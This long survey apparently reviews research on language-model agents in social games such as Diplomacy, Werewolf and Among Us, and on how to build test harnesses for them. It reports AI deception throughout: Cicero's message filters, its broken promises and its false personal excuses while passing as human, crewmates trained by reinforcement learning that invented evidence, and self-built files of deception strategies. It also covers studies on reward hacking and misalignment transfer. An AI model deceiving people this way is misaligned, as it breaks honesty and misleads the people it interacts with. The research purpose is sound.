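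To learn this connection, the model needed training messages labeled with intents, but the old games record only the orders players finally submitted. If those orders had been the labels, messages from players who promised support and then attacked would have taught the model to write friendly promises when the plan was to attack. Meta instead trained another model to infer which orders each message implied. It removed from that model's training data the 5% of turns most likely to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", a sign of deception. It also added an invented exchange after each message, in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. With these changes and a better starting model, the labels matched hand-written ones in 97% of test cases, up from 77%.

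Several filters then check each draft. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as references to the wrong territory or to moves that never happened. They were trained to distinguish human messages from deliberately corrupted ones, and they rejected 53% of drafts in the games against people. Another filter rejects a message if it makes Cicero's planned move seem less likely. Another estimates how a message would change the recipient's move and whether that would hurt Cicero. Simpler filters remove insults, repetition and small talk with no factual basis.

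### Forty games against people

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, and games ended after the game year 1908. If nobody had won outright by then, players split the score in proportion to the square of each player's supply center count. A player with ten centers facing six opponents with four each would score 100/196, or 51%. The average score is one seventh, or about 14%.

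Cicero averaged 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It placed tenth of all 83 players, but six of the nine ahead of it had played only one game. Among the 46 players with more than one game it came fourth, and among the 19 with at least five it came second, behind a player who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. These are strong results, but they come from fast games, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the time pressure probably helped hide Cicero's mistakes. In longer negotiations, people make more detailed plans and notice contradictions more easily.

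The players did not know that they were playing against a program. The site told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Meta revealed Cicero's identity only after the trial. According to Brown and colleagues, Meta waited because the team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and because some people in earlier no-press experiments had tried to find the program to attack it. No message during the 40 games suggested that a player had recognized it. One player mentioned in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread.

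### What Meta meant by honesty

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's designers, as saying that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" because its messages match the actions it currently plans, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". In a Reddit Q&A, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, added that the best human players rarely lie, because lying destroys trust. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* went further, claiming that the creators had removed Cicero's ability to lie.

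The designers' claim is considerably narrower, covering only statements about moves at the moment Cicero sends them. Cicero can still change its plan without telling anyone, and it can leave questions unanswered.

Cicero also withholds information by design. A model that writes from its true plans might warn a victim of an attack, so Meta built the third filter to prevent this. The filter compares eight drafts by how well Cicero's planned move would do after the recipient had read each one. If the drafts differ enough, which happens about 15% of the time, it discards the worst three. A draft that reveals an attack would rank below one that leaves the victim unprepared. The filter therefore favors, to some degree, messages that leave the recipient with a misunderstanding that helps Cicero, even though every draft starts from Cicero's true plan.

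Cicero's messages also do not always match its plans. In five games with an early version of Cicero, annotators found that 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the intent behind them. The filter for such contradictions caught 65% of them, but catching that many meant rejecting 24% of the other messages. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some messages that contradicted its plans therefore probably reached players in the league. The design can reasonably be described as "largely honest", but not as one that never produces such messages.

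### The North Sea messages

The survey *AI Deception* (*Patterns*, 2024) goes further and calls Cicero "an expert liar". In its main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea, which England held. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved in there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. *AI Deception* calls this premeditated deception, and argues that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before approaching England.

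Cicero could have produced these messages in at least three ways. The plan to attack may have stayed the same throughout, in which case the message to England contradicted it and the filter failed to catch the contradiction. Or the plan may have changed before the message to England and changed back afterward, since Cicero recalculates it with every message. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this second explanation is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception.

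The third possibility is that Cicero as a whole had no single intention that its messages could match or contradict. Meta used a separate machine for the conversation with each player so that Cicero could reply quickly enough in the league. The machines worked independently, and Brown and colleagues note that a message could be slightly out of date relative to the other conversations. The machine writing to England may therefore have been using a different plan from the one writing to Germany.

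Readers cannot tell from the transcripts alone which of these happened. They would need a record of the intent behind each message, which anyone who builds a similar test should save. The word "premeditated" suggests more than is known about the system. Cicero's planner chooses moves and does not plan a series of messages in advance. Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, without modeling how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

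But none of the three explanations makes Cicero's conduct honest. According to the LessWrong essay, Cicero told Germany in one message that England thought Cicero was supporting it. Cicero had therefore stated England's mistaken belief and was using it against England instead of correcting it.

### Changing plans after a sincere promise

By the traditional definition of lying, a promise is not a lie if the speaker means to keep it at the time. The LessWrong essay compares two people who back out of sharing a flat with a friend. One deceives the friend by pretending to be interested after signing for another place. The other sincerely agrees to share, then changes plans for a good reason, a job in another town. But if the second person says nothing for weeks while the friend turns down other flats, that silence begins to be deceptive.

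Cicero often resembles this second person. It can make a promise that matches its plan, find a better plan a minute later, and leave the other player relying on the promise. The promise was not a lie, but Cicero deceives the other player if it conceals the new plan to gain an advantage.

Cicero's promises are also weaker than they sound. When a person promises support, the listener assumes that it would take a fairly serious reason to break the promise. Cicero's method for choosing its final move only weakly favors keeping its word. It adds 0.003 × log τ(a) to the value of each action a, where τ(a) is the probability that a human would take that action after the same conversation. Suppose a human would keep a particular promise 99 times in 100. Breaking it then lowers its value relative to keeping it by 0.003 × log(99), or about 0.014, so Cicero would choose a betrayal that raised its expected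 final score by 1.5 percentage points. The calculation leaves out the loss of trust, which for a human player is usually the main reason not to betray an ally. A player who hears "I'll support you" from Cicero may therefore form a false belief about how firm the promise is, even if the promise is sincere.

*AI Deception* includes two other kinds of example, which show less about Cicero's strategy. Playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. It may have expected this, since it predicts what other players will do. But the language model could not look up the reasons for an earlier move, and Brown and colleagues say it was poor at explaining its actions. The reply is better read as an imitation of what a human would say after a betrayal.

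In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* calls this a bald-faced lie that may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The statement was false, but the honesty mechanism did not apply to it because intents cover only moves. Brown and colleagues report that the model often invented details about its personal life because such talk is common in human games, and that they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. Their list seems to have missed this excuse. Meta had designed the trial so that players would believe they were facing a human.

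The disagreement is partly about whether intention matters. *AI Deception* defines deception as regularly producing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it leads other players to accept, while recognizing that its designers aimed for honesty. By these definitions, the North Sea messages clearly show that Cicero deceived people. But they are only a few selected transcripts, and measuring how often it did so requires checking many promises against the moves that followed.

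### How much the conversation mattered

Wongkamjan and colleagues made such a comparison in 24 games between people and Cicero, as part of a larger test of whether Cicero wins through communication. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them they would face a program. Each turn allowed ten minutes of negotiation. Players entered their planned moves before negotiation began, marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked whether they believed each message they received.

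Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so picking winners at random would have given it about 14 wins. Supply centers are a fairer comparison. Cicero finished with more centers on average than people did for all seven countries, with the largest gap as Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and the smallest as Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

To see whether talking contributed to this, the researchers ran another 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote normally in a third of the games, sent only messages about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old human games in the rest. It made little difference in these games whether the messages made sense. Copies did best when they sent only messages about moves, but they gained only 0.2 more centers than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9).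 By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centers.

Meta's own simulations support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In games against six copies of Cicero, where an equal share of the score is 14.3%, a version that neither sent nor read messages averaged 10.5%. An agent that talked but imitated human moves instead of planning did much worse, averaging 4.5%.

Copies of Cicero are a poor substitute for people, who might respond more to what a message says. In the league games, talking to people did help Cicero coordinate, but less well than people coordinated with each other. Meta counted how often one player supported another's move and the other actually made it. This would have happened 2.1 times per game if Cicero had played the moves it planned at the start of each turn, before any talk. It happened 2.6 times with the moves Cicero played after talking, and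 3.5 times for the human players in the same games.

To compare promises with moves, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser that turns a message into a formal description of the moves it mentions. They counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it, and a persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

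| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments, share of messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. The figures are rough, because only 51% of the broken commitments the method flagged were real, and it detected 71% of all real ones. It also misses promises that don't name a move, such as an agreement to form an alliance. It counts both lies and honest changes of plan, so it doesn't show whether Cicero intended to deceive. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that Cicero won mainly by betraying people more than they betrayed each other.

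The players had the opposite impression. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor at spotting lies, recognizing only five of the 45 that people admitted telling each other. By their own account, they also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges.

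People also became better at identifying Cicero as each game went on. Their F-score, which combines the share of bots a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right (1 is perfect), rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. If the score treats Cicero as the target, a player who called every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.8, because most opponents were bots. The improvement during the game is therefore better evidence than the final score that Cicero's messages revealed it was a bot.

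Cicero's lower persuasion rate, 10.9% against 21.1% for people, may mean that its suggestions were less convincing, or that players discounted them because they had guessed that Cicero was writing. In Meta's league, nobody knew that a program was playing, but Meta did not record what players planned before they talked. An experiment that hid Cicero's identity and recorded players' plans in advance could distinguish between these explanations.

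## Training language models by playing social games

Cicero's language model learned to write by imitating people and was not rewarded for messages that helped Cicero win. Researchers have since improved what language models say and do in games by using reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely when it leads to a higher reward. The simplest method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a second program to choose among its suggestions.

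### Choosing among a model's suggestions

In Xu and colleagues' Werewolf agent, the language model first sorts what it has seen and heard into facts, potential truths and potential deceptions. It rates every player's reliability from 1 to 10 and treats statements from players rated above 6 as potential truths. Then it guesses each player's role and makes several proposals. A small network receives a numerical summary of the situation and of each proposal, and assigns each proposal a probability. Unlike Cicero's planner, this network can choose between sentences that nobody listed in advance.

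The network corrected habits like GPT-4's preference for rock in rock-paper-scissors. On the first night, the werewolves should pick their victim at random so that the doctor cannot predict the choice. An agent that used only the language model was biased toward killing Player 0, while the trained agent chose almost evenly among the players. When two players claimed to be the seer, one of them had to be a werewolf, yet the agent without training abstained from the vote with probability 0.69. The trained agent abstained much less often.

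To measure how much each part contributed, Xu and colleagues put one weakened agent at a time into games with six copies of the complete agent. The complete agent won 30% of its games on the villagers' side and 70% as a werewolf. Without the training, the language model chose among its own proposals, and the win rates fell to 23% and 61%. Asking for one proposal instead of several made almost no further difference, but also removing the analysis of statements and roles lowered the win rates to 16% and 54%. The analysis therefore helped almost as much as the training.

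In games with six human players, the trained agent won 52% of the time, the same rate as a human in its place. The language model alone won 42%. Xu and colleagues call the agent's performance human-level, based on the average of 160 recruited players, who knew which players were programs.

### Rewarding messages that change beliefs

An agent of this kind can say only what its language model would have proposed. Training the language model itself is harder, because the result of a game reveals little about the value of any one sentence. A crewmate in Among Us can identify the impostor and still lose because the others voted for someone else. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by rewarding each message separately.

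Their version of Among Us has four crewmates and one impostor on a small grid of rooms. In a meeting, each player speaks twice. Before the discussion and between messages, the harness prompts every living crewmate to name the player it would vote for and records the probability the crewmate gives each player. These answers have no effect on the game, but they provide two training signals.

The first teaches crewmates to listen. Since the harness has a record of who the impostor is, it can penalize each crewmate by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the crewmate gave to the impostor. The penalty falls from 1.61 when *p* is 0.2 to 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, so the model learns to identify the impostor from what it saw and what the others said.

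The second signal teaches the models to speak. The harness adds up the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the impostor, and the speaker's reward is the change in this sum after its message. Suppose Green is the impostor, and crewmates Blue, Red and Yellow assign Green probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, for a sum of 1.3. Blue says that Green was leaving the room where the body lay. Red's probability rises to 0.6 and Yellow's to 0.5, so the sum becomes 1.9 and Blue earns 0.6. Green then accuses Blue. If Red's probability falls to 0.45 and Yellow's to 0.35, the sum drops by 0.3, and Green earns 0.3 because impostors train on the same signal with its sign reversed. A constant sets how much these rewards count relative to winning the game.

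Sarkar and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, both this model and a 7-billion-parameter version won less than 20% of their games as the crew. Reinforcement learning on game results and completed tasks improved the smaller model considerably, and adding training signals for listening and speaking doubled that improved win rate. Most of the additional gain came from listening. The speaking reward added relatively little because models that had learned to listen already shared their suspicions. When the researchers then trained impostors and crewmates against each other for several rounds, the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The impostors had learned to copy the way crewmates talked and to accuse someone else.

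In the example, Blue would earn the same 0.6 if it had made up the sighting, because a reward for correct beliefs doesn't require the speaker to be honest. The trained crewmates did sometimes make up evidence to persuade the others to eject the real impostor, even though lying is usually seen as the impostor's job in hidden-role games. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behavior potentially dangerous outside the game.

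### Training the whole model against itself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, using only the result of the game as the reward. Each model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the winner wrote more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely.

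Some seats are better than others, so the method subtracts the seat's running average in that game from each result. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average is 0.2, so a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. The second player's average is −0.2, so a win counts as 1.2 and a loss as −0.8. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it returned only a move such as "bet".

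Self-play training on all three games raised the raw 4-billion-parameter model's average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18.7% to 59.5% across six games, three of which were new to it. An ordinary instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) won 57.6% in the same comparison, so self-play brought the raw model to roughly the level that standard training reaches.

Three games are also very few. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new ones. Fixed code handles rewards and hidden information, so a mistake in the new rules cannot reveal an opponent's cards. A second language model then independently writes the same game from its description, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. Their student model first imitates a larger model's reasoning in these games and then plays against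 itself.

A model can also learn from play without any change to its weights. *Social Intelligence in Verifiable Games* (2026) describes a loop over 21 social games in which a model plays, reflects on the results and writes a playbook for later games. The playbook helped the weaker side in unbalanced games, as well as smaller models. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 built up a file of lessons from its own games, including elaborate strategies for deceiving others. Researchers can read such a file much more easily than they can interpret a change in weights, but anyone can also paste it into another prompt. *Triadic Werewolf* warns that the same loop could produce deceptive prompts for use outside games.

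### How training goes wrong

The most noticeable failure is that messages stop being English. Sarkar and colleagues penalized their models for departing from the original language model, much as Meta's planner penalized departures from human play. When the penalty was too low, the models were writing random tokens (fragments of text) in meetings after a few rounds of training, and their play stopped improving. The models also chose game actions by producing special tokens. Training made these tokens more likely everywhere, so they began to appear in the middle of discussions. The researchers fixed this second problem by also training the models to predict their next observation, which kept their language intact.

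Private conventions are harder to spot because they raise the win rate. In some runs, the crewmates learned to stay silent in meetings and vote against whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. In others, they stayed in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or see who left. Both tricks won nearly every game in the first round of training, but they would fail if the impostor knew about them or a crewmate did not. Sarkar and colleagues prevented them by freezing one crewmate during training, so the others always had a teammate who would not adopt a new convention.

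In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) found the same problem in Hanabi, where agents trained on recorded games scored well with familiar partners and much worse with unfamiliar ones. Mirakhor also had language models play Among Us against different models instead of copies of themselves. Performance dropped most for impostors, which suggests that a model's own copy is unusually easy for it to deceive.

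Liu and colleagues trained a model against only one fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%. But it improved less on reasoning tests than the self-play model did, and they concluded that it had learned to exploit that opponent. The self-play model's win rate against its own recent versions stayed between 50% and 53% throughout training, but this rate cannot measure progress because both players improve together.

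Results against a single outside opponent can also be misleading. On Pig Dice, a game that none of these models had trained on, the model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash but 1.1% against the models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker. Anyone who trains an agent should therefore test it against several opponents that played no part in its training, and read its messages as well as count its wins.

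Sharing one set of weights between opposing roles may also cause problems. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) warns that when the same model is trained both to write harmful prompts and to resist them, the two objectives can become entangled and the attacker may refuse to attack. An impostor that shares its weights with the crewmates could plausibly develop a similar reluctance to deceive, which a tester might mistake for honesty.

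### Trained agents in the MindGames competition

The MindGames competition, held in 2025 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, let trained agents play against agents from other teams. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games, including Secret Mafia, a six-player game related to Werewolf. One division admitted only models with public weights and at most about 9 billion parameters. Across the competition, some teams fine-tuned their models, or trained them further on chosen data, while others left the model unchanged and added memory, structured prompts or code.

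The most successful systems repeatedly relied on explicit structure around the model, as Xu and colleagues' agent did with its sorted evidence. The rankings compare whole systems, so a fine-tuned model's high rank doesn't show how much its training contributed. The Secret Mafia rankings are doubtful even as a comparison of systems, because a few agents made so many invalid moves that another agent could rise in the rankings by making none while its opponents failed.

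The organizers have since released a fixed set of highly ranked entries from the small-model division, chosen for their low error rates. A team could play its model against this set before and after training, with the same prompts and tools both times. The difference in results would measure what the training added, which the competition's rankings cannot do.

### Does game training improve general reasoning?

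Liu and colleagues claim that training language models on games also improves their performance in other subjects. They tested their models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which appeared in training. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after training on games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%.

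Models that had already had further training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model that DeepSeek had trained to reason rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. A raw model has not yet learned to work through a question and finish with a clear answer. Games may teach it to do this, but other tasks might too, and Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ordinary problems.

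Li and colleagues trained each student model to imitate the same teacher, Qwen3-32B, on the same amount of text, and varied only the tasks. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks, in percent.

| Student model | Before training | Non-game problems | Three SPIRAL games | GameSmith games | GameSmith games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
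| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

For the first three models, most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was about a game. Training on the new games raised their scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points more than training on the non-game problems. Mistral's model scored 5.8 points higher with the non-game problems than with the new games, and the three SPIRAL games did not help it at all. Models trained on the stronger model's moves without its reasoning scored far below where they had started (28.8% for the smallest), so the benefit must come from the written reasoning.

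Self-play after imitation added between 0.3 and 2.8 points with a new way of estimating the average result for each game and seat. With the method from SPIRAL, self-play on the same games added at most 1.7 points and slightly lowered the scores of two models.

Games have a practical advantage because the game engine determines who won, while the non-game problems needed answers that people had checked. But the experiment doesn't show that self-play teaches reasoning better than reinforcement learning on other problems, because Li and colleagues did not give the students trained on non-game problems a comparable second stage. On this evidence, game transcripts are good material for teaching a small model to reason, and competition itself adds a small and uncertain benefit.

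*Stratagem* (2026) suggests that winning may be a poor training signal because a reward at the end of the game reinforces everything the winner wrote, including rules such as "King beats Queen" that are useless elsewhere. Its method gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning would also apply outside the game. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that self-play can produce brittle skills, but it also notes that MARSHAL, a method that adds cooperative games, improved performance on tests in which several models reason together.

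SPIRAL and GameSmith both use two-player games without secret teams, so their results can't show whether practice at persuading or deceiving a group improves reasoning.

### Does rewarding deception make a model less honest elsewhere?

A direct test of whether deception learned in games spreads to other tasks would train two copies of a model on the same hidden-role game, reward deception in only one, and then compare their honesty on unrelated tasks. No known study from 2025 or 2026 does this. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a model to play Werewolf, asserts that bluffing in a game is fundamentally different from deception in the real world. In the same passage, it urges that such abilities be confined to games, which makes sense as a precaution only if they might spread.

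Research on other kinds of training gives some reason to expect that behavior learned in social games could carry over to other situations. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that a model became dishonest in other situations when as little as 1% of its otherwise ordinary training data showed a model behaving badly. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes "vulnerability games", which are tasks with deliberate loopholes and no other players. Models learned to exploit the loopholes, and these skills carried over to new tasks.

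In other experiments, learned misbehavior spread little. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. It sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar tasks but did not become more broadly misaligned. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, the same kind of cheating led to strong, general misbehavior, but researchers had also trained that model on synthetic documents. Whether cheating leads to broader misbehavior may therefore depend on what else the model has learned about its own behavior.

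Comparisons between existing models can't settle the matter. The benchmark paper *Among Us* tested 18 models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively better at deceiving than at detecting deception. But these models differ in many other ways, and they were not trained on deception games. *Lies We Can See* compared 12 models' win rates as impostors with their scores on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. The correlation was weak (−0.16) and could easily have arisen by chance.

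The evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from other settings to games, is better. *Four Bridges* (2026) applied two methods developed elsewhere to make models more honest, and both reduced deception in a new game. One method trains the model, and the other adjusts its internal activity while it runs. With the second method, stronger adjustments to Qwen3.6-27B steadily reduced deception. Honesty in a game therefore seems to share at least some common basis with honesty elsewhere, though this doesn't show that rewarding lies in a game would make models less honest elsewhere.

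In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) compare the effects of training a model on correct and incorrect answers. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of bloggers and commit to an answer, which was wrong 29% of the time. They then trained some copies of the model on its correct answers and others on its incorrect ones. In one version, the two training sets contained identical reasoning and differed only in the final word. Both kinds of training changed the model's answers to unrelated questions about topics censored in China by about the same amount. Without the copies trained on correct answers, the change might have looked like an effect of training on incorrect ones.

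A wrong answer is a lie only if the model knows better, so Africa and Pfau also selected 34 persuasive wrong answers. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, recovered the author's true gender in 74% of these cases, which suggests the model often had the right information. Training on these 34 answers made the model's answers about China somewhat more dishonest but had no effect on MASK. Telling the model to play a deceiver made no consistent difference.

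Africa and Pfau suspect that general dishonesty requires conditions beyond false answers, such as a stable role, private information that the model can use over time, and repeated reward for successful concealment. An impostor trained by reinforcement learning would have all three.

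## Setting up a game test for a language model

A language model that has never trained on a game can use only what it learned from its original training text and what the harness provides. The harness's designer therefore decides much of what the test measures, starting with the choice of game.

### Choosing the game

Common choices include Coup, Avalon, Secret Hitler and Blood on the Clocktower. In Coup, each player holds two hidden character cards and can claim the power of any character, such as the Duke's power to take three coins, whether or not they hold that card. Any opponent can challenge the claim. A player caught bluffing loses a card, a challenger who is wrong loses one, and the last player with a card wins. Avalon and Secret Hitler are hidden-role games in which players approve small teams. In Avalon, the team's members secretly choose whether a quest succeeds, while in Secret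 Hitler a president and a chancellor choose which of three randomly drawn policies to enact. Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but longer, and it gives each player a different ability and lets dead players keep talking.

| Game | Probability | Hidden roles | Private alliances | Physical alibis | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Central | No | No | No | Short hands, but a test needs many |
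| Coup | Central, with a deck small enough to count | Hidden cards, no teams | No | No | Short |
| Werewolf | Minor | Yes | Werewolves only, at night | No | A few days and nights |
| Avalon | Minor | Yes | No | No, but quest results are public | Three to five quests |
| Secret Hitler | Important | Yes | No | No, but enacted policies are public | Up to ten policies |
| Among Us | Minor | Yes | No | Yes | Many small moves, a few meetings |
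| Blood on the Clocktower | Important, since some information is false | Yes | Yes | No | Long |
| Diplomacy | None in the rules | No | Central | No | Dozens of turns |

When a game involves chance, players can blame luck for their own choices. A Secret Hitler president draws three tiles from a deck that starts with 11 fascist and 6 liberal ones, so even an honest president has a 24% chance (11/17 × 10/16 × 9/15) of seeing only fascist tiles on the first draw. A fascist president who has just discarded a liberal tile can claim to have drawn three fascist ones. Chance also means that a fair comparison needs more games. Imran rejected poker because it depends more on the starting cards, and instead had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 53 games of Coup. This only partly solved the problem, because Coup was too easy for the models, and luck seemed to matter more than skill.

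Imran also preferred Coup to Mafia because Coup doesn't force players to lie. Werewolf, a version of Mafia, mostly shows how well a model lies when it has to. A Coup player can win without claiming cards it doesn't hold, so the game also shows how often a model chooses to bluff. All six models bluffed at times.

Models' training data probably includes strategy advice for every game in the table. Imran acknowledges that good play in Coup may partly be recall, and suggests inventing a game that no model has been trained on. Duffy and colleagues argue that Diplomacy is too open-ended to memorize. That is plausible for whole games but less so for the first few turns, since players have named and analyzed the standard openings for decades.

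### The first harnesses for language models

In O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023), players search a locked house for a key while one of them is assigned to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors discuss it and vote to banish someone. O'Gara tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the more advanced model was the better killer in 18 of 24 pairwise comparisons. The killers' other actions did not explain the difference, so O'Gara attributed it to more persuasive talk. He could separate the effect of talk from that of other actions only because the harness recorded actions and votes as well as the winner.

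*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) added rule-based bots as a baseline. Playing the good side against evil bots, ChatGPT won 22.2% of its games, while a good-side bot won 38.2% in the same setting, so the difficulty of the good side alone does not explain ChatGPT's low win rate. Rule-based bots give every model the same opposition and cost almost nothing to run, but they provide little test of persuasion.

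In *AmongAgents* (2024), the text version of Among Us, Chi, Mao and Tang gave the players different personalities. They found that the best models of the time could understand the rules and choose actions that suited the situation. Assigned personalities produce more varied games, but they make it harder to tell whether an impostor's recklessness comes from the model or its instructions.

*Werewolf Arena* (2024), by Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, has players bid for the chance to speak. Before each turn, every player rates the urgency of speaking from 0 to 4. The highest bidder speaks, and ties favor a player whom the last speaker mentioned. Players can therefore stay silent as a strategy, as people do when they play in person. In a tournament between Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT models, the two families showed different strengths in reasoning and communication. The drawback is that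 a model's win rate partly reflects how readily it bids, since a talkative model gives the others more evidence to judge it by.

### Describing the board and listing the moves

Diplomacy needs a more detailed description than these games because as many as 34 units can occupy a map of 75 provinces. If the model received only a list of units and borders, it would have to work out every threat itself, so Duffy and colleagues' harness calculates much of this beforehand. For each unit, the harness gives the model the neighboring provinces, the nearest enemy units, the nearest supply centers it does not control, and a route to each. It uses separate maps for armies and fleets because an army cannot cross water unaided.

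Such help has to be correct. The published example, for an Italian army in Venice, lists Tyrolia as an unclaimed supply center, but Tyrolia has no supply center on the standard board. The example also gives a three-step route to Vienna when two steps are enough. It may differ from what the models saw in play, but in a live harness, mistakes like these would send armies after worthless provinces, and readers of the results would blame the model. A builder should check a sample of the generated descriptions against the game engine's data before running any games.

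The harness lists legal moves to reduce notation mistakes. In the baseline prompts, the list includes support for the player's own units but omits support for other players' units, so the model has to work out those moves from the map. A model that seldom supports an ally's attack may be disloyal, or it may just be choosing from the list.

In games with phases, the harness can prevent illegal behavior by offering each player only the actions valid at that moment. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes a harness for Blood on the Clocktower that does this, so nobody can talk at night or vote before a nomination. Ordinary code replaces the human storyteller, who normally runs the game and has some freedom in what to tell the players. This changes the game slightly. When the Empath, a role that learns how many of its neighbors are evil, is drunk or poisoned, a human storyteller may give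 it a right or a wrong number. The program always gives a wrong one, so a player who knows this and suspects poisoning can rule that number out.

### What the model remembers

A long game produces more text than some models can use well, so the builder has to decide what to keep. Clocktower Radio has each model compress the game's history into a short-term memory of fixed size, then compress that again at the end of each day. This is partly to imitate human forgetting, since the game's designers balanced it for people. But the test also measures how well a model summarizes. If a model gives an alibi on the first day and its summary drops it, the model may contradict itself on the third day, and an evaluator could mistake this for a lie. Saving every summary with the full record lets the evaluator check whether the alibi was dropped.

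Duffy and colleagues have each player keep a private diary. After the negotiations, the model uses it to summarize what the players agreed, rate every rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and record its intended moves, including whether it means to keep its agreements. Duffy and colleagues tell the model that it will not see the full conversation when it writes its orders, so the diary helps it play. The diary also provides the kind of record that would have settled the argument about Cicero's North Sea messages.

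Including more of the game's history in the prompt does not always help a model. Duffy and colleagues found that Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, tended to repeat the orders it saw from earlier turns. Removing the order history from the prompt clearly increased the share of orders that succeeded.

Imran's harness stores the reasoning behind each Coup move but never shows it to the model again. If the model falsely claimed to be the Duke, it can see the claim in the public log and check it against its hand, but it has to reconstruct why it bluffed. A test of planned deception would need to give the model private notes.

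### Who speaks, and when

In Duffy and colleagues' harness, all seven players write their messages at the same time, either to chosen rivals or to everyone. They see the replies in the next round, and the benchmark allows three rounds before each set of moves. This removes the advantage of speaking last, but it also prevents players from interrupting or answering at once, so a proposal, a counteroffer and an acceptance use up all three rounds. Clocktower Radio has players act one after another and shuffles the order at the start of each phase, which spreads the advantage of a late turn evenly over many games.

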